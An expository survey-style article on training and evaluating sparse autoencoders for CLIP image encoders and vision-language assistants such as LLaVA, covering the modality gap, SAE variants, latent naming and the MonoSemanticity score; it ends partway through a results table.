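# Sparse autoencoders on CLIP, vision transformers and vision-language models

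## Image encoders, vision-language assistants and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. Each layer of the larger network represents the input as a long list of numbers, called the activation vector, whose individual entries rarely have a plain meaning. The SAE rewrites this vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called the dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one recognisable concept. The method became popular for studying language models. From 2024 onwards, researchers also applied it to image encoders such as CLIP, which turn a picture into vectors, and to vision-language assistants such as LLaVA, which take a picture and a question and reply in text.

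### From pixels to a joint embedding space

CLIP's most studied versions encode images with a vision transformer, a design that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted from language models. The network cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches of $P \times P$ pixels. It flattens each patch into a list of pixel values, multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed width, and adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. It also puts an extra vector, the class or CLS token, which corresponds to no patch, at the front of the sequence.

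All these vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets every vector take in information from every other, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP) transforms each vector separately. Each step adds its output to the existing vector, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the CLS token summarizes the whole image. The other vectors, one per patch, are the image tokens. In CLIP's ViT-L/14 model, which has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, a picture of 336 by 336 pixels yields 24 × 24 = 576 image tokens and one CLS token.

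CLIP itself comes from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), whose authors trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million images with their accompanying text. For a batch of $N$ pairs, each encoder produces $N$ vectors, scaled to length 1. Training then raises the cosine similarity of the $N$ true pairs (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors) and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones. With $x_i$ for the image vectors and $y_i$ for the text vectors, the image-to-text half of the loss is

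$$\mathcal{L}_{I \to T} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i \cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

and the other half swaps the roles of image and text. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates near misses from matches. CLIP learns it during training and ends at 0.01, where a lead of 0.05 in cosine similarity already makes one caption about 150 times as probable as another. The loss depends only on differences between similarities. A matching pair has to be closer than the mismatched ones, and it can satisfy that while still lying some way apart.

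In practice the pairs do lie apart. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found that CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the space they supposedly share, and named the separation the modality gap, a modality being a kind of data such as image or text. They measured it as the difference between the two centres,

$$\Delta_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} y_i ,$$

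and on 5,000 captioned photographs its length came to 0.82, in a space where no two vectors can be more than 2 apart.

The cause of the modality gap is still in dispute. Liang and colleagues observed that an untrained encoder maps its outputs into a narrow cone, that encoders with different random starting weights produce different cones, and that the contrastive loss then preserves the distance between them. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists rival explanations, including mismatched training pairs, too little training and biased information in the data. In the cleanest test so far, reported in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), Mager, Nassar and Hansen gave two encoders identical starting weights and fed both of them altered copies of the same handwritten digits, so that neither the data nor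 the initial weights could separate the outputs. At a temperature of 0.01, a gap opened almost at once. Separate starting cones are therefore not necessary for a gap, although the networks in this test were tiny compared with CLIP. Whatever the cause, a sparse autoencoder trained on both image and text vectors has to reconstruct two clusters separated by an offset.

### How an assistant reads an image

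LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, joins CLIP's image encoder to an existing language model. The encoder turns the picture into image tokens $Z_v$, and a learned matrix $W$, the connector, maps them to vectors of the width that the language model uses for words:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v .$$

The language model receives these vectors in one sequence with the embedded words of the user's question and generates its answer one word-piece at a time. LLaVA's developers trained it in two stages. They first adjusted only $W$, using 595,000 image–caption pairs, and then adjusted $W$ and the language model together, using 158,000 examples of instructions and answers for the chatbot version. They never changed the image encoder, so a dictionary trained on CLIP also works on the copy of CLIP inside LLaVA. Researchers can use that dictionary to alter the image information the language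 model receives without retraining anything.

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) studied what the language model receives in LLaVA-1.5, a later version of LLaVA with a small MLP as its connector and 576 image tokens per picture. They replaced the tokens covering an object, and those immediately around it, with an average token. The model then stopped naming the object in about 72% of the cases where its description had originally included it, so information about an object is largely located at the object's own position. The image tokens have no readable meaning if they are decoded through the model's vocabulary when they enter the language model. They move towards related words only as they pass through the layers. It is unclear whether a dictionary learned from text would fit such vectors.

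### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious place to look for concepts is the neuron, one coordinate of the activation vector. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows a typical polysemantic case from CLIP, a neuron whose strongest images range from cellphones to rulers. (Some CLIP neurons respond both to a thing and to its written name, but there the two inputs share a meaning.)

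One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. The overlap causes interference, since each active concept looks like a faint trace of others. If most concepts are absent from most inputs, the interference stays small enough for the extra capacity to be worthwhile. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

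That result is from a toy model. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large networks, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to represent each feature separately, and dictionary methods can find interpretable directions even without superposition.

Comparisons of neurons with dictionaries also depend on what counts as a neuron. Inside an MLP, the activation function acts on each coordinate separately, which gives some reason to expect concepts to line up with coordinates. The residual stream has no such feature, so its axes could be rotated, with the surrounding weights rotated to match, and the network would compute the same thing. Elhage and colleagues therefore reserve the word "neuron" for the MLP case, but work on CLIP often applies it to residual-stream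 coordinates too. Those coordinates are a weak baseline, since there was little reason to expect each one to represent a single concept.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Take an activation vector $v$ with $d$ numbers. The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b$, multiplies by a matrix and applies a sparsity rule $\sigma$, which sets most of the results to zero:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(v - b)\big).$$

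Each entry of $z$ is a latent. The decoder multiplies each active latent by its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, adds the results up and restores the offset:

$$\hat v = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b .$$

Training adjusts the matrices and the offset so that $\hat v$ comes close to $v$ while few latents are active. In the simplest version $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero, and the loss is

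$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert v - \hat v\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1 ,$$

where the second term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' sizes and $\lambda$ sets its weight. No labels enter at any point. Someone has to work out afterwards what each latent responds to, usually from the inputs that activate it most.

The expansion factor is the number of latents divided by $d$. With an expansion factor of 8, a dictionary for CLIP's 1,024-dimensional vectors has 8,192 latents.

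Suppose a two-dimensional activation space has zero offset and three decoder directions, phone = (0.8, 0.6), ruler = (0.8, −0.6) and parrot = (−1, 0). A picture of a phone produces the activation (1.6, 1.2), and a picture of a ruler produces (1.6, −1.2). The first neuron has the value 1.6 for both, so it is polysemantic. The phone activation can be reconstructed exactly as 2 × phone, but also as 3 × phone + 1 × ruler + 1.6 × parrot. With more directions than dimensions, there are always many exact reconstructions, and only the requirement that few latents be active selects the first.

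The encoder must compute that answer in one pass. Suppose it takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, which gives 2.0 for phone, 0.56 for ruler and −1.6 for parrot. ReLU sets the parrot value to zero but leaves the 0.56, which is interference of the kind described above, so the reconstruction is inaccurate, at (2.05, 0.86). A rule that keeps only the largest value also removes the ruler value and reconstructs the activation exactly.

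### The standard variants

The L1 penalty is used in place of the number of active latents because a count gives no gradient for training. This has two side effects. First, a network could lower the penalty without using fewer latents by making all its latents small and its decoder directions long, so designers usually fix the length of each direction at 1. Second, the penalty also shrinks latents that should be active. In the example, with $\lambda = 0.4$ and only the phone latent in use, the loss is $(2 - z)^2 + 0.4z$, which is smallest at $z = 1.8$, although the right value is 2.

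TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents for each input, sets the rest to zero and trains on reconstruction error alone, with no sparsity penalty. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that TopK reconstructed language-model activations better than the ReLU version at equal sparsity, and that the advantage grew with dictionary size.

A fixed $k$ allows the same number of latents for a crowded photograph as for a blank wall. With $k = 1$, the small dictionary above would have to drop one object from a picture of a phone beside a ruler. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead keeps the $Bk$ largest latents across a batch of $B$ inputs, so complex inputs can use more and simple ones fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so an image's latents no longer depend on the other images in its batch. The paper reports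 better reconstruction at the same average sparsity, but it did not test whether people find the latents easier to understand.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, change the reconstruction target and can use any of these sparsity rules. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains several dictionaries of growing size, each contained in the next. For a set of sizes $\mathcal{M}$, the reconstruction loss is

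$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \big\lVert v - \big(W_{\text{dec}}^{1:m} z_{1:m} + b\big)\big\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $1{:}m$ means the first $m$ latents only. With 8,192 latents and the proportions used on CLIP in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, the first 512 latents must rebuild the activation unaided, then the first 1,536, then 3,584, then all of them. The early latents come under pressure to cover broad concepts and the later ones can add detail. Proponents argue that this reduces feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks one concept into several narrow latents. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) chose the design for that reason when its authors studied MAIRA-2, an assistant for reading medical scans.

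### Sparsity, reconstruction and dead latents

Two numbers accompany almost every dictionary. L0 is the average count of active latents per input. R² measures reconstruction against the crudest possible guess, the mean activation $\bar v$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert v - \hat v\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert v - \bar v\rVert^2}.$$

An R² of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than predicting the mean. Suppose the example's data are one phone, one ruler and one parrot, each at strength 2, and the L1 penalty shrinks every latent to 1.8. The squared errors add up to 0.12 and the squared distances from the mean add up to 11.52, so R² is about 0.99 with an L0 of 1.

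Sparsity and reconstruction accuracy trade off, because reconstruction is easier with more active latents. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) plotted this trade-off for CLIP and three other models, using 600,000 embeddings of captioned photographs. BatchTopK did slightly better than TopK and than JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent.

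Good values of both are weaker evidence than they seem. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary could give every activation its own latent, and so reconstruct it perfectly with an L0 of 1 while revealing no structure. They also found that when they replaced activations inside GPT-4 with their largest dictionary's reconstructions, a common fidelity score was 98.2%, but the model's prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

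A dictionary's nominal size can also mislead, because some latents never activate. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not activated for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, they found that up to 90% of latents died. They then initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added an auxiliary loss that uses dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. With these changes, only 7% of latents were dead in a dictionary of 16 million. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) identifies extreme values in a few dimensions of the activation vector as another cause of dead latents. Dead-latent counts from different papers are hard to compare, since a latent for something rare may look dead in a small sample but activate in a larger one.

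Three questions recur in the research on images. Are latents cleaner than the neurons they replace, by an agreed measure? Does one latent represent a concept in both pictures and text, or does the modality gap lead to separate latents for each? Can a dictionary trained only on a language model's text activations be used to interpret the image tokens that a connector feeds into the model?

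## Training a sparse autoencoder on an image encoder

An image encoder produces many vectors per picture at every layer. Training a dictionary on them means choosing which layer, images and vectors to use, and how wide and sparse to make the dictionary. These choices alone can make two dictionaries for the same encoder very different.

### Which vector to encode

The earliest sparse autoencoders for CLIP appeared in forum posts in 2024. In April, Hugo Fry described one trained on the CLS token of ViT-L/14, with an expansion factor of 64 and an average of 26 active latents per image. By August, Gytis Daujotas had extracted interpretable latents from CLIP's image encoder and used them to edit the output of an image generator. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) repeated Fry's set-up and got a similar result,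 with about 29 active latents.

A dictionary trained on the CLS token gives one short list of latents for the whole picture and doesn't show where anything is. Lim and colleagues therefore encoded the image tokens too. In ViT-B/16, a smaller CLIP encoder with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, this raised the average number of active latents per token from 25 to 149 under the same L1 penalty. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports 300 to 700 per image token in a related encoder, ViT-B/32, with the highest counts near the centre of the picture, compared with 20 to 50 per token in the language model GPT-2. Image tokens may well contain more features at once than word tokens do, but the GPT-2 dictionaries came from a separate release with its own training settings, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

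The remaining option is the joint embedding, which CLIP computes by multiplying the final CLS vector by a projection matrix. Captions are embedded in the same space, so one dictionary can encode both images and text, and researchers can compare its decoder directions with words. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained such dictionaries for four models. Because the joint embedding is the encoder's final output, a dictionary trained on it can't be used to study intermediate layers, and it does not fit the image tokens that LLaVA passes to its language model.

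### Layer and training images

The CLS token starts as the same learned vector for every image and gradually collects information through attention. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the CLS token at every layer of DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. They found that the token held almost no information in the early layers. Joseph and colleagues found that the number of active latents for the CLS token in ViT-B/32 rose around layers 6 and 7.

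Image tokens have content from the start, but the kind of content changes with depth. Lim and colleagues compared four layers on a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The strongest latents at layer 2 were hard to interpret, those at layers 5 and 8 responded to a triangular shape, and those at layer 11 responded to the bridge. Many studies therefore use layer 11 of 12, but the best layer depends on the purpose. Joseph and colleagues removed hair colour most effectively at layers 7 and 8, and land or water backgrounds at layer 2.

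Most of these dictionaries were trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, which is far smaller and narrower than CLIP's training set. A latent can form only for something in the training images, but latents learned from ImageNet often work on other datasets too. Lim and colleagues found a Christmas latent that also picked out Christmas objects and styles in four other datasets, while a latent for hockey and skating gave weak and unclear matches among photographs of flowers and pets. Joseph and colleagues trained some dictionaries on the faces and birds they wanted to study, so that the latents would cover the relevant attributes.

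The narrow training set also complicates the usual check on reconstruction, which is to put the reconstructed activations back into CLIP and measure its loss. In Lim and colleagues' test, the loss fell from 1.962 to 1.885, even though a reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original. A likely explanation is that a dictionary trained on ImageNet discards variation that CLIP needs for other images but that acts as noise on ImageNet images. But accuracy on ImageNet's classes fell from 68.25% to 64.82%, so the lower loss does not prove that the reconstruction is faithful.

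### Width and sparsity

Widening the autoencoder had only a modest effect. When Lim and colleagues increased the expansion factor from 32 to 128 on the CLS token of ViT-L/14, the squared error fell from 0.0028 to 0.0025 and the number of active latents fell from 36 to 28.

The sparsity penalty had a much larger effect. With no penalty, about 17,600 latents were active per picture and the error was zero to four decimal places, but 17,600 latents are no easier to read than the original 1,024 neurons. A penalty weight of 0.00008 reduced the number of active latents to 29, and a weight of 0.0008 reduced it to fewer than 6, with an error of 0.0069.

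The training loss doesn't show where along this range to stop. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, chose their penalty and learning rate by inspecting the resulting latents. That is a sensible way to get a readable dictionary, but because they selected for readability, the readability of their examples is weaker evidence.

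Even a well-chosen setting leaves many latents that nobody can interpret. Lim and colleagues sorted theirs by how often and how strongly they were active, and by label entropy,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c ,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of a latent's total activation that comes from pictures of class $c$. An entropy of zero means that a single class accounts for all the activation. One large group of latents was active rarely and weakly, and many of its members with high entropy had no discernible meaning. High entropy alone is not a fault, however. Among the frequent, strong latents, it often indicated a visual style that many classes share.

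### Maps of concepts, and what adaptation changes

A dictionary for image tokens can show where in a picture a concept appears. ViT-B/16 divides a picture into 14 × 14 patches, and the dictionary gives each of the 196 image tokens its own code. A latent's values at these 196 positions form a coarse map that can be laid over the picture as a mask. Lim and colleagues, who call their dictionary PatchSAE, show two pictures of hens in different styles. One latent is active on the bird in both, while latents for yellow and for netting are each active in only one picture.

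To summarize a whole picture, they count the patches on which a latent exceeds a threshold. If $h_{i,j}[s]$ is the value of latent $s$ at patch $j$ of picture $i$, the count is

$$a_i[s] = \sum_j \mathbf{1}\big(h_{i,j}[s] > \tau\big), \qquad \tau = 0.2 ,$$

and adding the counts for all pictures of a class gives a profile of that class. A side effect is that large objects and backgrounds weigh more than small details.

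Such a map shows where the encoder stores information about an object, which may not be where the object appears in the image, because attention has repeatedly mixed information between patches by layer 11. The two locations usually seem to match. When Neo and colleagues removed the tokens over an object in LLaVA, the model mostly stopped naming the object. A sparse autoencoder trained on the CLS token doesn't produce a map, so Olson and colleagues needed a separate attribution method to find the image regions that contribute to each latent's activation.

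Lim and colleagues used PatchSAE to study whether adapting CLIP to a new task makes its image encoder detect concepts it previously missed or connects concepts it already detected to the right classes. They studied MaPLe, an adaptation method that adds a few trainable tokens to both of CLIP's encoders and leaves all existing weights unchanged. Researchers can therefore use the same dictionary to encode the image tokens before and after adaptation, and compare the most active latents for each class.

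The latents prominent before and after adaptation mostly overlapped on 11 datasets. On a flower-species dataset, accuracy on the classes used for adaptation rose from 56% to 88%. An average of 10.8 latents per class stayed prominent, and only 0.01 became newly prominent. The clearest exception was EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images. Its accuracy rose from 43% to 73%, with 6.9 latents per class staying prominent and 4.1 becoming newly prominent. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly remaps existing concepts to classes.

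This argument has a gap, because a dictionary trained on the original CLIP has no latent for a concept that only the adapted model represents. Such a concept would go into the reconstruction error and not be counted. A second dictionary, trained on an adapted model, gave consistent results when the top latents were kept or removed. But that model was adapted to ImageNet, where accuracy had risen by only 4 points, so the finding is less certain for tasks that change CLIP more.

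### CLIP compared with an encoder trained without captions

Stevens and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on image tokens from layer 11 of CLIP's ViT-B/16 and of a similarly sized DINOv2 encoder. Each autoencoder had 24,576 latents and was trained on 100 million activations from ImageNet images. In CLIP they found a latent for Brazil, which responded to Rio de Janeiro, the national flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The closest candidate in DINOv2 responded to some of the Brazilian images, but the ImageNet images that activated it most strongly showed lamps. Another CLIP latent responded to accidents, both in photographs of cars and planes and in cartoons, and they again found no good counterpart in DINOv2.

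They attribute the difference to CLIP's training on language. The examples fit that explanation, but the researchers found them by browsing and did not count how many latents of each kind either dictionary contained. CLIP and DINOv2 were also trained on different images and with different objectives, so captions are not the only possible cause.

Olson and colleagues provide a count for DINOv2, and it suggests that an encoder can form broad categories without captions. They used WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings in which each ImageNet class has a place. For every latent they took the set $C$ of classes that activate it, found the smallest WordNet category containing all of them, and calculated

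$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|C|}{\text{number of ImageNet classes in that category}} .$$

A latent that responds to three of the four classes in a category scores 0.75. Across all 40 layers, 479 of 491,520 latents (only about one in a thousand) scored above 0.99, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of the 61,440 original neurons. Layer 36 had latents for whales, for woodwind instruments, and for sharks and rays together. The comparison with neurons is uneven because neurons are rarely zero, so they respond at least slightly to almost every class.

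Stevens and colleagues also tested their interpretations by changing latents. They encoded an activation $x$, set latent $s$ to a new value $z'_s$, decoded the result and added back whatever the original reconstruction had missed. Because the decoder is linear, this amounts to

$$x' = x + (z'_s - z_s)\, d_s ,$$

where $d_s$ is the decoder direction of the latent, so nothing else in the activation changes. Suppressing a latent for blue feathers changed a bird classifier's answer from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a latent for yellow feathers turned a tropical kingbird into a gray kingbird. In DINOv2, suppressing a sand latent at every patch changed the labels of the sandy patches to earth and water and barely affected the rest of the scene. These are well-chosen demonstrations, but the paper gives no success rate over all latents or pictures.

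### Do latents make better inputs for a classifier?

Another test of a dictionary is whether its latents are useful for something besides inspection. Olson and colleagues trained linear classifiers for ImageNet, some on the encoders' CLS embeddings and some on the latents, and tested them on four collections of images that look different from ImageNet's. They tried ReLU, TopK and gated dictionaries, the last of which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, at expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32. The type of dictionary made little difference to classification. The table gives accuracy in per cent at an expansion factor of 8, first with the embedding and then with the latents.

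| Encoder | ImageNet | New photographs | Sketches | Difficult photographs | Artistic renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.2 → 83.8 | 75.0 → 75.5 | 62.2 → 63.4 | 58.2 → 61.8 | 75.2 → 66.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 → 81.9 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 57.5 → 55.8 |
| ResNet | 80.1 → 78.3 | 68.6 → 66.4 | 28.8 → 25.4 | 5.0 → 2.6 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

Olson and colleagues conclude that latents improve generalization to unfamiliar data, but their results only partly support this. Averaged over the four shifted collections, accuracy fell slightly for both DINOv2 (67.6 to 66.7) and CLIP (55.8 to 55.4), and DINOv2 lost almost 9 points on the artistic renditions. ResNet, an older network trained only on ImageNet, got worse everywhere. DINOv2 and CLIP both improved on ImageNet itself and on new photographs of the same kind, as one would expect from a dictionary trained on ImageNet. Both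 also improved on sketches, DINOv2 by 1.2 points and CLIP by only 0.3. The researchers note that more tuning might have improved the classifiers that used the original embeddings.

### Giving latents names

Training produces numbered latents, and looking through pictures for thousands of them takes a long time. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, automated the job for dictionaries trained on CLIP's joint embedding. They embedded the 20,000 most frequent English words with CLIP's text encoder $T$ and gave each latent the word closest to its decoder direction $d_s$:

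$$\text{name}(s) = \arg\max_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \cos\big(d_s, T(v)\big) .$$

The dictionary was trained on about 3 million web images without their captions. Its latents included "turquoise", "sunglasses" and "asleep", which responded to sleeping animals of various species. In a user study, people found the pictures for a latent more consistent than those for a CLIP neuron, and they also rated the names as more accurate. Both advantages depended on how close a latent was to the word used as its name. Latents far from any word were often hard to interpret.

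The named latents retained most of the information that CLIP uses for classification. With ViT-B/16, a linear classifier using only the latents reached 79.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.2% for one using the embedding directly. This is stronger evidence that the dictionary is good than that the names are correct, because the classifier doesn't use the names.

The method always returns a word, even when none fits. Rao and colleagues found two latents named "bridges", one for arch bridges and one for suspension bridges. When they added those phrases to the vocabulary, each latent got the right one. When they removed "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known bridge of each type, so a reader who saw only the labels would think the latents detected those cities.

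A larger vocabulary cannot help name a latent that represents something found only in image embeddings. For example, a decoder direction may run along the modality gap, from the region of text embeddings to the region of image embeddings. All words lie at the text end, so they are about equally similar to this direction, and small accidental differences determine which word ranks first. The same happens with any visual property that varies between pictures but is not reflected in text embeddings. A low similarity score is a useful warning, but it could mean that the vocabulary lacks the right word, that the latent has no coherent meaning, or that the latent represents something clear that the text encoder does not. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the pictures that activate the latent.

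The decoder directions of a dictionary trained on an intermediate layer do not lie in the joint image-text space, so they cannot be compared directly with word embeddings. Researchers have to name each feature from the images that activate it or from the effect of changing it.

### A dictionary of words chosen in advance

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, avoid naming altogether by starting from words. Their dictionary is a fixed matrix $C$ with the text embeddings of 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases, all common in the captions of a large web collection. They dropped near-duplicates, so that no two entries have a cosine similarity above 0.9. For each image embedding $z$, an optimizer then looks for a few non-negative weights:

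$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \lVert Cw - z \rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda \lVert w \rVert_1 .$$

SpLiCE is therefore not an autoencoder, as it has no encoder to train. It typically describes a picture with 5 to 20 words.

Image embeddings cannot be built from text embeddings while the modality gap separates them. To address this, Bhalla and colleagues subtract the average image embedding from the images and the average word embedding from the words, then rescale every embedding to length 1. Leaving out this step made the results worse on all three of their measures.

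The method also assumes that CLIP adds concepts together. To test this assumption, two pictures were placed on one canvas, and the canvas's embedding was approximated as a weighted sum of the pictures' separate embeddings. The weights were close to one half each, and the cosine similarity between the sum and the true embedding was about 0.76. Addition is a fair approximation for pictures and a better one for text, where the similarity was 0.88.

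SpLiCE is good at summarizing collections of images. In CIFAR100, a standard set of small pictures, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman", while the clothing words for "man" included "uniform" and "tuxedo". The researchers then looked through the "woman" class and found that at least 70 of its 600 pictures showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

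A fixed vocabulary keeps much of CLIP's ability to classify but reconstructs the embeddings poorly, often no better than random directions do. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the missing part is non-semantic, such as lighting or camera angle. But some of it must be semantic, because many ImageNet classes are animals that the vocabulary cannot describe well, such as the red-breasted merganser, and adding the class names raised accuracy considerably. Words can also sometimes describe photographic style, as when SpLiCE correctly labelled one picture "macro shot". The vocabulary misses whatever lacks a common short phrase. A learned dictionary can at least assign a latent to that, even if nobody can name it.

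### Why a second training run gives different latents

A fixed vocabulary has the advantage of being the same every time. A learned dictionary starts from random decoder directions, so a different random seed leads to different latents. Some of the difference is just in the order of the latents. Researchers can correct for that by pairing each direction in one dictionary with the closest direction in the other and measuring how similar the pairs are.

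The remaining differences arise because many dictionaries reconstruct the same activations almost equally well. One run might represent dogs with a general dog latent and several for coat and size, while another has a separate latent for each group of breeds. The two have nearly the same loss, so the starting point determines which one training reaches. Rare concepts are especially likely to be represented differently between runs, because imprecise directions for them add little to the total error. An interpretation based on a single run may therefore depend as much on that run as on the encoder.

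Fel and colleagues (2025) address this in *Archetypal SAE* by limiting where decoder directions can go. In an ordinary dictionary a direction can point anywhere. In theirs, each direction $d_s$ has to be a weighted average of real activation vectors $a_j$:

$$d_s = \sum_j w_{sj}\, a_j , \qquad w_{sj} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_{sj} = 1 .$$

Training now adjusts the weights $w_{sj}$ instead of the direction itself. The $a_j$ are the centres of clusters of activations, which keeps the number of weights manageable. All directions then stay inside the region that the data occupy, known as its convex hull, so they can differ far less between two runs. They can still differ because the weights also start from random values.

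The restriction can exclude the direction for a concept that never occurs alone. If every bridle in the training pictures is on a horse, the direction for a bridle by itself may lie outside the hull. A relaxed version of the method therefore lets each direction move a small, bounded distance from its weighted average, which improves reconstruction but slightly reduces stability.

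## Scoring whether a unit responds to one concept

A sparse autoencoder's training loss does not measure whether each latent responds to one concept, and anyone who shows only a few latents can pick the clearest ones. Several groups have therefore proposed automatic scores for any unit (latent or neuron). They all rest on the assumption that a unit is monosemantic if the images that activate it resemble one another.

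### The MonoSemanticity score

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, by Pach, Karthik and colleagues, introduced the MonoSemanticity score (MS) and used it to compare CLIP's neurons with latents trained on the same layers. The calculation needs a large and varied set of images that played no part in training the dictionary, here the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. A separate image encoder, DINOv2, turns each image into a vector, and the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ of two vectors measures how alike images $n$ and $m$ are. The next step rescales the unit's activation $a_n$ on each image, so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1:

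$$\tilde a_n = \frac{a_n - \min a}{\max a - \min a} .$$

Each pair of images then gets the weight $\tilde a_n \tilde a_m$, which is large only if the unit responds strongly to both. The score is the weighted average of the similarities:

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m} .$$

The score can range from −1 to 1. A latent for close-up pictures of koalas scored 0.9. Because the score weights the images, nobody has to decide how many of a unit's top images to include.

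In a set of five images, the first two show parrots and have a similarity of 0.9, while every other pair has a similarity of 0. A latent with activations 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 gives weight only to the parrot pair, so it scores 0.90. A neuron with activations 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 also gives the parrot pair a weight of 1, but five other pairs add 2.25 to the total weight and nothing to the weighted similarity, so the neuron scores 0.9 / 3.25 = 0.28.

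An earlier preprint of the paper gave a formula that divides by the number of pairs, through a factor of $1/N(N-1)$, instead of by the summed weights. Under that formula, the latent and the neuron in the example both score 0.09, and no unit that is active on few images can score high. A latent active on 1% of the images gives weight to only about one pair in 10,000, so its score could not exceed about 0.0001. The published version divides by the summed weights and reports the same scores as the preprint, up to 1.00, so the preprint's scores must also have come from dividing by the summed weights.

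Computing the score pair by pair is slow, because 50,000 images form 1.25 billion pairs. Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, found an equivalent formula that goes through the images only once. If $h_n$ is the embedding of image $n$, scaled to length 1, then

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\lVert \sum_n \tilde a_n h_n \rVert^2 - \sum_n \tilde a_n^2}{\left(\sum_n \tilde a_n\right)^2 - \sum_n \tilde a_n^2} .$$

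This cut the time for 50,000 images from 18.8 minutes to 0.9 seconds. The formula also shows that, for a unit active on many images, the subtracted terms are negligible and the score is roughly the squared length of the activation-weighted average embedding. That average is longer when the images' embeddings point in more similar directions.

### Latents and neurons in CLIP

Pach and colleagues trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries on the CLS token of CLIP ViT-L/14 at four layers, and on the joint embedding, with about 20 active latents per image. The best neuron scored 0.01 at every layer. The best latent scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and the dictionary's type and width. The table gives the average score for the Matryoshka dictionaries, with the best score in brackets.

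| Layer | Neurons | Latents, equal width | Latents, 4 times as wide | Latents, 64 times as wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.01 (0.01) | 0.05 (0.84) | 0.05 (0.95) | 0.03 (1.00) |
| 17 | 0.01 (0.01) | 0.09 (0.86) | 0.11 (0.93) | 0.06 (1.00) |
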